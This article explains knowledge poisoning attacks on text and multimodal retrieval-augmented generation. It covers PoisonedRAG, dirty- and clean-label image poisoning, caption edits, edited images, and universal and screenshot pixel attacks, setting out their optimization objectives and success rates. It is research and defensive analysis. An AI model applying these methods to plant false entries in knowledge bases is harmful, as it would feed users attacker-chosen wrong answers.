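# Knowledge poisoning attacks on multimodal retrieval-augmented generation

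## How multimodal RAG works, and how PoisonedRAG attacks its text-only form

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up material in an outside collection and gives it to a model, which uses it to answer a question. In multimodal RAG, the collection, and sometimes the question, contains images as well as text, and the answer comes from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers use RAG because a model's training data ends at some date and has gaps, and because models invent fewer facts when their input includes the relevant material. In a knowledge poisoning attack, an attacker adds entries to the collection to make the system give answers of the attacker's choosing, without changing the model.

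The multimodal attacks build on a scheme developed for text-only RAG. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions the attacker must meet, one for the search and one for the answer.

### The path of a question

Suppose a user asks which animal stands on top of the fountain in a certain market square. The system searches a knowledge base, a collection of entries such as images with captions. The operator has already used an encoder to turn each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry as a point in space. Related items lie close together in this space. An encoder turns the question into an embedding too. The retriever then ranks the entries by how close their embeddings are to the question's and returns the top k, where k is often as small as five.

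The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some retrievers use the dot product without the division. Either way, for a question Q and a knowledge base D, with encoders f for questions and g for entries, retrieval amounts to

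Topₖ(Q; D) = the k entries e in D with the largest Sim(f(Q), g(e)).

When the collection includes images, the encoders must map images and text into the same embedding space. Many systems use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a similar model. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned images. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A photograph of a stone heron therefore ends up close to the words "a stone heron", so a written question can retrieve an image directly.

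Some systems add a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retrieved entries. The retriever embeds the question and each entry separately, which makes searching millions of entries feasible. A reranker typically scores the question and one entry together, which is slower but more precise. The generator, here the vision-language model, then receives the question and the top-ranked entries and writes the answer, "a heron". *Ask in Any Modality* (2025), a survey of over 100 papers, describes the same sequence with refinements such as rewriting the query before retrieval or retrieving in several rounds.

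No step in this basic sequence checks whether an entry is true. The retriever and the reranker score only relevance, and they do so imperfectly. *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured retrieval on OK-VQA, a benchmark whose questions about photographs require outside knowledge. Recall among the top five passages was 50.57% with an off-the-shelf CLIP retriever and 74.63% after fine-tuning for the task.

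### Text questions and questions with an image

Multimodal systems differ in what they compare with what, and the difference decides what an attacker has to forge.

The fountain question was text only. In the systems that Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attack in *MM-PoisonRAG*, the retriever first ranks the images in the knowledge base by comparing their embeddings with the embedding of such a question. A reranker and a generator follow. Captions don't affect the first ranking, so an attacker who wants an entry retrieved must supply an image whose embedding is close to the question's.

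In the other design the user supplies an image along with the words, for instance a photograph of the fountain with the question "When was this built?" The words alone would match thousands of entries, so the photograph has to do most of the work. *Poisoned-MRAG (2025)* targets systems of this kind, which match the question and its image to image-text pairs. Luo and colleagues give a common way of computing the match. With E_I for the image encoder and E_T for the text encoder, a question made up of image I and text T has the embedding E_I(I) + E_T(T), and an entry with image J and caption C has the embedding E_I(J) + E_T(C). Multiplying out the dot product of the two sums gives four terms:

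E_I(I)·E_I(J) + E_I(I)·E_T(C) + E_T(T)·E_I(J) + E_T(T)·E_T(C).

An entry can rank higher because its image resembles the user's image, its caption resembles the user's words, or the two cross terms are high. An attacker can craft the image, the caption or both, but a caption that echoes the question contributes only part of the total score.

*One Pic Is All It Takes* covers a variant without captions, in which the knowledge base consists of screenshots of document pages and the retriever receives the text as an image.

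### Who can add entries

The attacker must be able to write to the knowledge base or to a source that feeds it. Zou and colleagues list several people who can: anyone who edits Wikipedia, if the system draws on Wikipedia; anyone who posts fake news or runs a website, if it draws on the open web; and insiders, if a company keeps a private collection. Ha and colleagues add malicious sellers. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of documents. That estimate comes from research on training datasets and does not cover how long a false edit would survive in a knowledge base that its operator refreshes or reviews. But the attack needs only a handful of entries, so it could still be feasible even if the figure were much lower.

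In knowledge poisoning, an attacker adds entries to the knowledge base to change the system's answers. These poisoned entries leave the retriever and generator unchanged and take effect once the retriever can find them. In the older practice of training-data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which developers build a model, and the damage ends up in the model's parameters. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to do to a retriever or generator released by a large company such as Meta or Google. HV-Attack, by Luo and colleagues, leaves the knowledge base untouched and alters the user's own image with a bounded perturbation, a change to its pixels kept under a fixed limit so that the image looks much the same to a person.

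### PoisonedRAG

In text-only RAG, the entries are passages and the generator is an ordinary language model. The attacker picks some target questions and a target answer for each. For example, Zou and colleagues use the question of who runs OpenAI, with "Tim Cook" as the target answer. Their attacker cannot read the knowledge base, query the generator, or see the generator's parameters. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic where a product uses a publicly available retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither see those parameters nor query the retriever.

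Write Q₁ to Q_M for the target questions, A₁ to A_M for the target answers and Γ for the set of poisoned entries, with N entries per question. The attacker's problem is then

maximize over Γ: (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ; Topₖ(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Aᵢ ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximize is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's answer. Solving this directly is impractical. The usual optimization methods need the generator's parameters, which the attacker lacks, and even with them the computation would be very large and the result might not carry over to other models.

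Zou and colleagues replace the problem with two conditions on each poisoned entry P. The retrieval condition requires P to rank among the k entries that the generator receives; otherwise P cannot affect the answer. The generation condition requires the generator, given P, to produce the target answer. When constructing P, they require this to hold with P as the only context, reasoning that an entry that succeeds alone is more likely to succeed alongside others. They call both conditions necessary, but this form of the second is a proxy, because a passage that produces the target answer alone may fail to do so when the generator also receives four correct passages.

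The two conditions can pull against each other. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which would rank at the top and convey no answer. A fluent false passage has the opposite weakness, since its wording may lie too far from the question for the retriever to pick it up. The solution in PoisonedRAG is to write P as two parts joined together, P = S ⊕ I. A language model drafts I, and the attacker checks that a model given I alone returns the target answer. S then has to raise the similarity of the whole to the question without spoiling the effect of I:

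S = the text S′ that maximizes Sim(f(Q), g(S′ ⊕ I)).

An attacker with white-box access to the retriever can use gradients to search for such a text, and otherwise uses the question itself as S.

The experiments used 100 factual questions from each of three public question-answering datasets. By default, the attacker added five passages per question, the retriever returned five, and Google's PaLM 2 generated the answer. On Natural Questions, whose knowledge base holds 2,681,468 clean texts, the attack succeeded 97% of the time in the black-box setting for the retriever. The version Zou and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 has the same formulation and headline result. Their baselines include each part of the split used alone, which shows what each contributes.

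| Poisoned text (attack success rate) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Both parts, black-box retriever | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Both parts, white-box retriever | 97% | 94% | 90% |

Copies of the question alone filled the retrieved set on all three datasets but almost never changed the answer to the attacker's. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the false passage alone often missed the top five, and adding the question fixed this. On HotpotQA, the retriever found nearly all the false passages without the question, so adding it made little difference. Access to the retriever's parameters did not raise the success rate in these runs. Zou and colleagues suspect that the gradient search this access allows slightly damages the meaning of the text, while the plain question may even help meet the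 generation condition.

These figures depend on the ratio of poisoned to clean texts retrieved. With five poisoned texts added and five texts retrieved, nearly everything the generator received was poisoned. When the retriever returns more texts than the attacker added, some are clean and the success rate falls. The scoring was also somewhat generous, since an answer counted as the attacker's if it contained the target string. When Zou and colleagues judged the answers by hand, the black-box success rate on Natural Questions was 98% for PaLM 2, but for GPT-4 it dropped from 97% to 92%.

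The size of the knowledge base, by contrast, offered little protection. The attack's success rate on the Natural Questions targets was 95% even among 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages. Other users would hardly have noticed the attack, because the black-box version's texts were retrieved for only 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions and changed none of the answers.

The two conditions also apply to images, with little change. *Poisoned-MRAG* restates them for image-text pairs, and in *PoisonedEye*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) design their poisoned entry to have one property for retrieval and one for generation. However, PoisonedRAG's text-only method fails as a baseline against the systems that *Poisoned-MRAG* targets.

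### Later attacks on text

PoisonedRAG succeeds by outnumbering the correct texts, since it injects five texts per question and the collection may hold few correct ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined 50 queries from Natural Questions and found that for most of them fewer than three of the top five texts were truly relevant. They then limited the attacker to one text per question and compared attacks across four GPT models. Black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to between 52% and 69% on Natural Questions, although the retriever still found its text 99% of the time. The generation condition had weakened because the poisoned text now competed with other retrieved texts.

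Their own attack, CorruptRAG, keeps the two-part split, but the second part also discredits the correct answer as out of date. It reached 85% to 97% on the same dataset. Unlike the earlier attack, it requires the attacker to know the correct answer, which they can usually get by asking the system beforehand. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also use a single document, and strengthen it with a chain of connected evidence and appeals to authority. With GPT-4 as generator, they report 86% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

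In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PoisonedRAG was much less effective against a pipeline closer to commercial practice, which splits documents into chunks before embedding them and reranks the chunks it retrieves. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate dropped from 88.2% in the simple pipeline to 13.25%. They attribute this partly to chunking, which can separate the part of a text that attracts the retriever from the part that carries the false answer. To measure how much similarity to the question a document loses when it is chunked, they divided the similarity of its best chunk by that of the whole document. For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was 0.319 with 128-character chunks, well below the 0.70 at which, in their tests, rerankers reliably kept a chunk.

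The other cause is the reranker, which favors passages that read coherently and answer the question directly. Nie and colleagues built an attack that accounts for chunking and reranking, and it reached 92.19% in the full pipeline. This fell to 55.8% without its reranker objective and 43.4% without its coherence objective. They call the reranker objective the most important one, but removing the coherence objective lowered the figure more, so the relative weight of the two remains unclear.

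Not every additional check on retrieved text reduces the attack's success this much. Zou and colleagues had already tested PoisonedRAG on CRAG, in which a small model grades the retrieved texts for relevance, and the attack still succeeded 78% of the time on Natural Questions. The 13.25% figure therefore applies to a particular combination of chunking and reranking, and to an attack that was not designed to handle either. Multimodal systems may also contain a reranker, as the pipeline of Ha and colleagues does. An attacker who plans for it has to craft content that this third model, between the retriever and the generator, also ranks highly.

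## Attacks on chosen questions

Like PoisonedRAG, the attacks in this section target questions chosen in advance. Whether an entry is retrieved now depends heavily on its image, and the false content can be in the text, the image or both.

### Why false text alone falls short

Three research groups have tried text-only poisoning on multimodal systems, and it failed each time. *Poisoned-MRAG* includes PoisonedRAG as a baseline on InfoSeek and OVEN, two benchmarks that pair each question with a photograph. PoisonedRAG had a retrieval rate of 5% and a success rate of 0% on InfoSeek, and 29% and 2% on OVEN. In *Spa-VLM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found success rates of 1% on InfoSeek and 2% on Encyclopedic-VQA, a similar benchmark built on Wikipedia. Their retriever compares only images in its first pass, so a false passage without a similar image never reaches the later stage that processes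 text. When they added a suitable malicious image but put it in a separate entry from the malicious text, the success rate was 0%.

The third test, from an appendix by Ha and colleagues, shows that an attack can fail even when the retriever returns the poisoned text. In one version, the retriever never returned the text. In another, they attached the text to the original image, and the retriever returned the entry for 43.2% of the questions. The generator gave the attacker's answer to 4.8% of the questions in both versions, so the false text seems to have had almost no effect even when the generator received it.

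### False text with an image to carry it

In *Poisoned-MRAG*, the user supplies a photograph with the question. Each poisoned entry pairs an image that helps the retriever find the entry with a text that leads the generator to the target answer. The dirty-label and clean-label forms of the attack differ in the image.

The dirty-label form reuses the user's own query image. In the fountain example, the attacker would add a copy of the photograph the user is going to submit, with a text that gives a false construction date. Using an exact copy makes the image part of the match as strong as possible. The name comes from training-data poisoning, where a dirty label is one that doesn't fit its example. Here, the false text may not fit the image.

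The clean-label form starts with an image that matches the false text and adds a bounded perturbation to move the image's embedding toward the query's. A person who inspects the entry sees a matching image and text. This form is more demanding because the attacker needs an encoder to optimize against, and the bound on the perturbation limits how far the embedding can move.

Averaged over eight vision-language models from 2024, the dirty-label attack succeeded 98% of the time on InfoSeek and the clean-label attack 90%. On OVEN, the averages were 94% and 86%. The InfoSeek knowledge base held 481,782 image-text pairs, but the test used only 50 questions, so the eight-point gap between the attacks is four questions per model on average.

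The setup favored the attacker. *Poisoned-MRAG* adds five poisoned entries per question and the retriever returns three, so poisoned entries could fill everything the generator received, as in PoisonedRAG's default test. The dirty-label form also requires the attacker to have the user's image in advance, which is plausible for a company logo, a product photograph or a picture widely shared online, but much less plausible for a photograph the user has just taken.

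Yu and colleagues drop this last assumption. Their attacker doesn't know the user's image, only what kind of thing it will show, but does have white-box access to the retriever and the reranker. The attacker collects other photographs of the same kind of thing, computes their embeddings and groups these into clusters. The cluster centers, V₁ to Vₖ, stand in for the unknown query image. The attacker then takes a picture of something else entirely and looks for a bounded perturbation that solves

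maximize over P: cos(E_I(P), Vⱼ),

where P is the altered picture and E_I the image encoder. To a person, P still shows the unrelated subject, but its embedding lies among those of the target category. The mismatch doesn't affect the answer, because in this system only text reaches the language model that writes it.

The attacker's text must get past the reranker, which compares it with a joint embedding of the user's image and question. The attacker therefore optimizes the text to resemble an approximation of that embedding, and has a vision-language model rewrite it until the text leads to the target answer.

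With five poisoned entries per question, the attack succeeded on 87% of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions, using a knowledge base of two million Wikipedia articles, and on 83% of the InfoSeek questions, using one of 100,000. The tests covered 2,000 target questions in all. The reranker gave no protection, since success without it was 83% on both datasets. A reranker had sharply reduced PoisonedRAG's success on text, but this attack optimizes for the reranker from the start. A wider first search helped more, cutting success from 83% to 65% when the retriever passed on 50 entries instead of five, because more clean material competed for the top place.

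### A false image with a false caption

Ha and colleagues call their attack on chosen questions "localized" and their attack on all questions at once "globalized". In their text-question system, the generator receives both the retrieved image and its caption, and the localized attack falsifies both. The attacker chooses a wrong answer, writes a caption that supports it, and uses a text-to-image model to make an image that matches the caption.

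An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can go on to improve the picture. Starting from the generated image I, the attacker searches for the image

I* = the I′ within the perturbation limit of I that maximizes cos(E_I(I′), E_T(Q)),

where E_T is the text encoder. This is the retrieval condition written as an objective, and it compares a picture directly with words. An attacker without access to the retriever has to skip this step and hope that the generated picture is close enough to the question already. That version also worked on MultimodalQA, though less often.

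Ha and colleagues tested the attack on MultimodalQA and WebQA, two benchmarks of questions answerable from images. The results below are for an attacker with access to the retriever.

| | MultimodalQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 125 | 1,261 |
| Poison retrieval rate | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| Attacker's answer given | 56.8% | 23.0% |

The two MultimodalQA rates mean that the poison was retrieved for 111 of the 125 questions and the generator gave the attacker's answer for 71. If that answer arose only through the poison, the attack succeeded in about 64% of retrievals. This figure is slightly too high, because the text-only test produced the attacker's answer for 4.8% of questions, or six, with no poison retrieved. Subtracting six from the 71 gives about 59%. Either way, the poison failed in more than a third of the cases in which it was retrieved.

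On WebQA, the retriever found nearly every poisoned entry, but the generator gave the attacker's answer less than a quarter of the time. The main difference from MultimodalQA is that the generator receives two entries instead of one, so a clean entry can accompany the poisoned one and contradict it. PoisonedRAG was similarly less effective when its attacker could add only one text per question.

The choice of questions, by contrast, probably raised the attacks' success rates. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that the models failed to answer without retrieval, which left 125 of 229 for MultimodalQA and 1,261 of 2,511 for WebQA. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the retrieved material, but it removes questions that the generator might have answered correctly from its own knowledge despite the poison.

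### A false caption on an unchanged image

Some operators control the images in their collection but let other people edit the text around them. Product listings and news archives often work this way. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) studies an attacker who can change only the captions, tags and descriptions.

The attack depends on a retriever that compares the question with both parts of an entry. For a question Q and an entry with image J and caption C, they assume the score

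α E_T(Q)·E_I(J) + (1 − α) E_T(Q)·E_T(C),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the image. The attacker can't change J, so the first term is fixed and only the second can rise. If α were 1, as in a system that ranks by images alone, editing the caption would do nothing for retrieval.

A caption that simply matched the question might look out of place beside its image, and a system could check for that. The attacker therefore solves a constrained problem:

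maximize over C: E_T(Q)·E_T(C), subject to E_I(J)·E_T(C) ≥ τ,

where τ is the lowest similarity between image and caption that the attacker will accept. In practice, a language model writes a pool of candidate captions that contain the false claim. The attacker discards those that fall below τ and keeps the one closest to the question. Edemacu and Shokri describe the attacker as black-box for both the retriever and the generator, but this selection needs some encoder to compute the embeddings, so a real attacker without access would have to use a substitute.

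The attack added one poisoned caption per question and was tested on four retrievers with two generators, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The highest success rate was 91.6% on MultimodalQA and 66.7% on WebQA. The 91.6% came from a system whose retriever, SigLIP, had found the correct image for only 15.2% of the questions before the attack, so the poisoned caption had little competition. CLIP had found the correct image for 96.5% of the questions before the attack. Its poison retrieval rate was 40.4%, and the attack's success rate was 50.0% with BLIP-2 and 40.1% with LLaVA.

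The success measure also inflates these figures. It counts an attack as successful if the model's answer appears word for word in the poisoned caption, even if the retriever didn't return that caption. On WebQA, SigLIP retrieved the poison for 11.4% of the questions, but the success rate with BLIP-2 was 25.4%. At least 14% of the questions therefore counted as successes without the poison being retrieved, perhaps because ordinary wrong answers happened to match words in the caption.

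The loss of accuracy is better evidence that the attack does harm. With CLIP and BLIP-2, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 31.3% on MultimodalQA and from 36.0% to 5.8% on WebQA. These results are hard to reconcile with the 4.8% that Ha and colleagues measured when they attached false text to an original image, at a similar retrieval rate. The looser scoring probably explains some of the difference, and the generators and the wording of the false text may explain more.

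### A false image with no false text

Many systems never show the generator a caption. They may write their own captions for indexing and then pass only the image to the generator, so an attacker's text has no effect on the answer. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacks such systems with false images. The attacker adds one image per question, controls no text, and has black-box access to every component.

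The attacker starts from a real image that shows the correct answer and edits only the detail that the question is about. For example, if the question is how many toes a rooster has, the attacker would alter only the feet in a photograph of a rooster. One model plans the edit, a second carries it out, and a third checks that the new image supports the wrong answer.

A small edit satisfies the retrieval condition because most of the image stays the same. Liang and colleagues consider two kinds of retrieval. In the first, the system captions each image and compares the question with the caption. A captioning model mostly describes the whole scene, so its caption is unlikely to mention the altered toes. In the second, the system compares the question directly with the image's embedding, which a local edit barely changes. The edit satisfies the generation condition because the generator processes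 the image together with the question, which directs its attention to the feet.

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on questions from WebQA, adding each poisoned image to a collection of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs. Among 30,000 photographs, the retriever ranked the poisoned image first for 57% to 88% of the questions, depending on the collection and the models involved. The whole attack succeeded on 40.16% to 65.40% of the questions with six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The retriever ranked the poisoned image first less often as the collection grew. With a CLIP retriever and photographs from the COCO dataset, the rate fell from 88.65% among 1,000 images to 66.75% among 30,000.

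Those photographs come from general-purpose collections, so a poisoned picture of a rare bird probably had few other pictures of that bird to compete with. An encyclopedia's image collection would be a harder test. The success rates also leave out failed edits, because the tests used only the 4,416 of 6,046 poisoned images (73%) that the checking model accepted. If every rejected image counted as a failure, the success rates would drop to roughly 29% to 48%. Liang and colleagues exclude the rejected images because an attacker can check images before adding any. An attacker with time could also try again after a rejection.

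When the generator received the poisoned image, edits that changed a color succeeded 86.9% of the time and edits that replaced an object 83.0%, but edits to the layout of a scene succeeded only 53.9% of the time and edits to a count 58.0%. Layouts and counts may have been harder for the generators to read accurately from an image.

Liang and colleagues also asked each generator the questions without any image. On questions that a generator had answered correctly this way, the poisoned image still changed its answer to the attacker's 62.4% of the time on average, so the attack doesn't depend on gaps in the model's knowledge. It did succeed more often on hard questions, which two other models had both answered incorrectly beforehand (76.4%), than on easy ones, which both had answered correctly (63.3%). This supports the suspicion that a test restricted to questions the models can't answer,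 such as that of Ha and colleagues, overstates success on ordinary questions.

### Transfer to other retrievers

An attacker often won't know which retriever a system uses. A perturbation that exploits one encoder's parameters might not work on another, so attacks of this kind are the most vulnerable to a wrong guess. Ha and colleagues optimized entries against CLIP and tested them on OpenCLIP and SigLIP, where the localized attack still worked. This may be because all three encoders learn to match images with captions, and the poisoned image shows something relevant to the question even before the attacker perturbs it.

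Liang and colleagues edit images without optimizing them for a specific encoder. Among 30,000 COCO photographs, the same edited images reached retrieval rates of 66.75% with CLIP, 76.75% with SigLIP and 84.05% with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, the newest of the three. The newest model's rate may be highest because a better retriever is better at finding images that suit the question, including false ones.

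Captions gave less consistent results. Edemacu and Shokri measured a poison retrieval rate of 86.5% with SigLIP on MultimodalQA but only 11.4% on WebQA, where the other three retrievers returned the poison for 89% to 94% of the questions. Yu and colleagues report success rates of 85% with OpenAI's CLIP image encoder and 83% with EVA-CLIP's. Their attacker knows the encoder's parameters, so these results show that the method works on both encoders, but not whether images made for one would work on the other.

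### Comparing the success rates

It is tempting to rank the attacks by their headline figures, from 98% down to 23%. The tests differ too much for that.

| Attack | Poisoned entries added per question | Entries or texts used for the answer | Target questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, InfoSeek | 5 | 3 | 50 | 98% dirty-label, 90% clean-label |
| Yu and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 2,000 in all | 83% to 87% |
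| Ha and colleagues, MultimodalQA | 1 | 1 | 125 that models failed without retrieval | 56.8% |
| Ha and colleagues, WebQA | 1 | 2 | 1,261 that models failed without retrieval | 23.0% |
| Edemacu and Shokri, MultimodalQA | 1 | 1 | 230, unfiltered | 36.6% to 91.6% |
| Edemacu and Shokri, WebQA | 1 | 2 | 2,511, unfiltered | 24.2% to 66.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1,260 with a verified poisoned image | 40.2% to 65.4% |

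The ratio of poisoned to clean entries alone could account for much of the spread in rates. The two attacks with the highest typical rates add five poisoned entries per question, while the lowest rate for a single attack, 23.0%, comes from a test in which the generator received one poisoned entry alongside another entry. Nobody has tested the localized attack with five poisoned entries, or the dirty-label attack with one poisoned entry against two clean ones, on the same questions.

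The figures aren't comparable even between papers that share a benchmark. Three of the papers use WebQA, but each uses a different selection of its questions. Edemacu and Shokri score an attack by looking for the answer's words in the poisoned caption, while Liang and colleagues have a model judge whether the answer means the same as the attacker's. The 66.7% for false captions and the 23.0% for false images with false captions therefore don't show that an attack is stronger when it leaves the image alone. The attackers also have different access. One has the user's photograph, another has the retriever's parameters, and a third can only publish a picture and wait for the system to collect it.

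## Attacks in which one entry affects many questions

Attacks on chosen questions need at least one new entry per question. Other attacks use a single entry to affect many questions by giving it an embedding close to all of theirs. Such an entry can't hold a separate false answer for every question, so attackers usually aim for one fixed reply or for any wrong answer.

### Why the center of a group is a good target

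Scale all embeddings to length 1, and write q₁ to qₙ for the questions and p for the poisoned entry. The average similarity between the entry and the questions is

(1/n) Σᵢ p · qᵢ = p · m, where m = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ.

The entry's average similarity to the questions is largest when p points in the same direction as m, the average question, and it then equals ‖m‖. Since ‖m‖² is the average of all the dot products qᵢ · qⱼ, this maximum is the square root of the questions' average similarity to one another. In a hypothetical large group of questions with an average similarity of 0.64 to one another, the best possible entry would have an average similarity of 0.80 to them.

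An entry with a high average similarity to the questions may still not be retrieved, because it has to outrank the clean entries on each question. One entry can therefore affect the most questions when the questions are similar to one another and the clean entries match them only loosely.

### A whole category of questions

*PoisonedEye*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, begins with an attack on a single question. The attacker meets PoisonedRAG's two conditions by adding one image-text pair instead of five texts.

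The class attack extends this to every question about a category of images, for example any photograph of a railway station. The attacker can't know which photograph a user will submit, so the target is the center of the category:

maximize over P: cos(E_I(P), c), where c = (1/n) Σᵢ E_I(Jᵢ).

Here J₁ to Jₙ are sample photographs from the category, and P is the poisoned image. By the square-root relation, a new photograph of a station will often be closer to an image near c than to an ordinary photograph of another station. The accompanying text has to work for any question in the category, so unlike CorruptRAG's text, it can't argue against a particular correct answer.

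Yu and colleagues also target cluster centers when their attacker lacks the user's photograph, but they add five entries per question, while Zhang and colleagues add one for the whole category. Zhang and colleagues describe their attacks as highly effective across several datasets, retrievers and generators. In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) reran the class attack without any defense. It succeeded on 81.15% of questions on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and 62.67% on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show objects and animals.

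### All questions at once

The globalized attack by Ha and colleagues also removes the restriction to one category. It exploits the modality gap in encoders such as CLIP, where text embeddings form one cluster and image embeddings another, even after training. An image can therefore be far from its own caption, and a written question may be much closer to other questions than to the image that answers it.

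An invented two-dimensional example shows how this helps the attacker. Two questions lie at angles of +10° and −10°, and the images that answer them lie at +70° and −70°. Each correct image is 60° from its question and scores cos 60° = 0.50. A poisoned image at 0° is 10° from both questions and scores 0.98 with each, so the retriever ranks it first both times. If the correct images were at +15° and −15° instead, each would score 0.996 with its question, and the retriever would rank it above the poisoned image. The attack works in the first case because the poisoned image is inside the text cluster and the clean images are outside it.

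For questions Q₁ to Qₙ, the attacker looks for the image that solves

maximize over P: Σᵢ cos(E_I(P), E_T(Qᵢ)).

This is n times the average similarity from before, so the best direction is that of the average question. The objective does not require the image to show anything relevant. An attacker who also has the reranker's and generator's parameters can add terms for them, so that the same image passes reranking and disrupts the answer.

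Ha and colleagues' headline figure of 0% accuracy under their attack doesn't hold in every setting. With five poisoned entries and white-box access to only the retriever, the attack cut LLaVA's accuracy on 125 MultimodalQA questions from 59.2% to 8.8%. With one poisoned entry and access to every component, it cut accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.6% on WebQA, but to between 1.6% and 23.2% on MultimodalQA.

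The paper's discussion of MultimodalQA also conflicts with its table of results. The text reports a recall of 0.4% and no correct answers, but the table shows between 2 and 29 correct answers out of 125. The paper also states that access to every component lowers accuracy further than access to the retriever alone, which the table contradicts for LLaVA on MultimodalQA. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access anyway, because the attacker with more access adds one entry instead of five.

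As with the localized attack, the tests used only questions that the models had failed to answer without retrieval, which makes the damage look larger. On these questions, pushing the correct entry out of the results is nearly enough to bring accuracy to zero, even if the generator ignores the poisoned entry.

The attacker also had unusual access to the task's own questions and optimized the image on them, so the results don't show how well it would work on other questions. Unlike the localized attack, the globalized attack transferred poorly between retrievers, probably because its image ranks high as a result of how one particular encoder responds to the perturbation.

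### Screenshots of document pages

Some systems store each page of a document as a screenshot to avoid extracting its text, tables and charts separately. An attacker who alters the screenshot's pixels can affect both retrieval and the answer. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on retrieval in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*. They point out that images are easier to optimize than text. An attacker has to change text by swapping whole tokens, but can shift pixel values gradually in the direction that raises the similarity score.

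They attacked two retrievers, with access to the parameters of each. DSE represents a page by a single embedding. ColPali keeps many embeddings per page, each for a small patch of the image, and compares them with the embeddings of the question's tokens:

MaxSim(Q, I) = Σₜ maxⱼ (qₜ · vⱼ),

where qₜ is the embedding of the question's token t and vⱼ that of patch j. Each token counts only its best match on the page.

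Zhuang and colleagues optimized one screenshot on about 30,000 questions, added it to about 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots, and tested it on 3,610 new questions. They repeated this with 100 starting pages, chosen as the least relevant to the test questions. The figures below are for their most effective method, which changes the page's pixels directly.

| Share of new questions with the altered page in the | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
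|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 11.8% | 32.4% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| ColPali | 10.3% | 20.5% | 26.4% | 52.0% |

Zhuang and colleagues emphasize the top-10 figures, but a generator often receives five pages or fewer, so the first two columns matter more for RAG. Even so, a page unrelated to nearly all of these questions came first for about one in ten of them. For groups of ten similar questions that the attacker knew in advance, the altered page came first every time.

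The attack was much less reliable on other collections. Zhuang and colleagues added a screenshot, optimized on the Wikipedia questions, to ten collections from ViDoRe, a benchmark for retrieving document pages. With DSE, it reached the top five for 69% of questions in one collection and 53% in another, but for 7% or fewer in each of the remaining eight. The rate was 1% on a collection of French documents and questions. Adding 100 altered screenshots, each optimized for a different cluster of questions, raised the rates to between 3% and 89%. Broad attacks also needed changes that a reader would notice, since subtle changes were enough only for small groups of known questions.

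*One Pic Is All It Takes*, by Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, adds the generator. The attacker inserts a single image, which has to meet both conditions through its pixels alone, by solving

minimize over P: λ_R L_R + λ_G L_G.

L_R falls as the image becomes more similar to the target questions. L_G falls as the generator, given the image along with other pages, becomes more likely to produce the target reply. The weights λ_R and λ_G balance the two terms. In the targeted form of the attack, L_R also penalizes similarity to all other questions, so that the system does not retrieve the image when other users ask them. In the universal form, every question is a target and the reply is always the same unhelpful one, which makes the system useless.

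When the attacker had access to both models, the universal attack worked with CLIP as the retriever. An earlier version of the paper gives results for a collection of corporate sustainability reports with 11 test questions. CLIP ranked the image first for 7 or 8 of the 11, depending on the generator, and the generator gave the target reply whenever it received the image. When ColPali was the retriever, it never ranked the image in its top five. The generator still gave the target reply in 64% to 100% of cases when the researchers gave it the image directly, so the attack on ColPali failed at retrieval.

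The modality gap partly explains the difference. Plots of the embeddings showed a distinct gap for CLIP but a minimal one for ColPali and GME, another recent retriever that withstood the universal attack. As in the example with correct images at ±15°, clean pages in ColPali and GME lie close to the questions and are hard to outrank. Before the attack, top-1 recall was 51.9% for ColPali and 13.4% for CLIP. ColPali's similarity calculation also accounts for part of its robustness.

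ColPali's robustness is compatible with the 20.5% top-five rate that Zhuang and colleagues measured, because their attacker could alter the page visibly, had thousands of questions to optimize on instead of about 40, and didn't have to control the generator. ColPali is therefore harder to attack with one subtle image than with one heavily altered page.

Shereen and colleagues also tried an intermediate attack, which aimed to make the generator give the same reply to five similar questions. CLIP and ColPali retrieved the image for all five questions, and GME for three. The replies matched the target exactly with CLIP and GME, but with ColPali their similarity to it was only about 0.1, where 1 is an exact match. The goals of getting the image retrieved and producing the target reply may have competed here, since both had to be met within the same limit on pixel changes.

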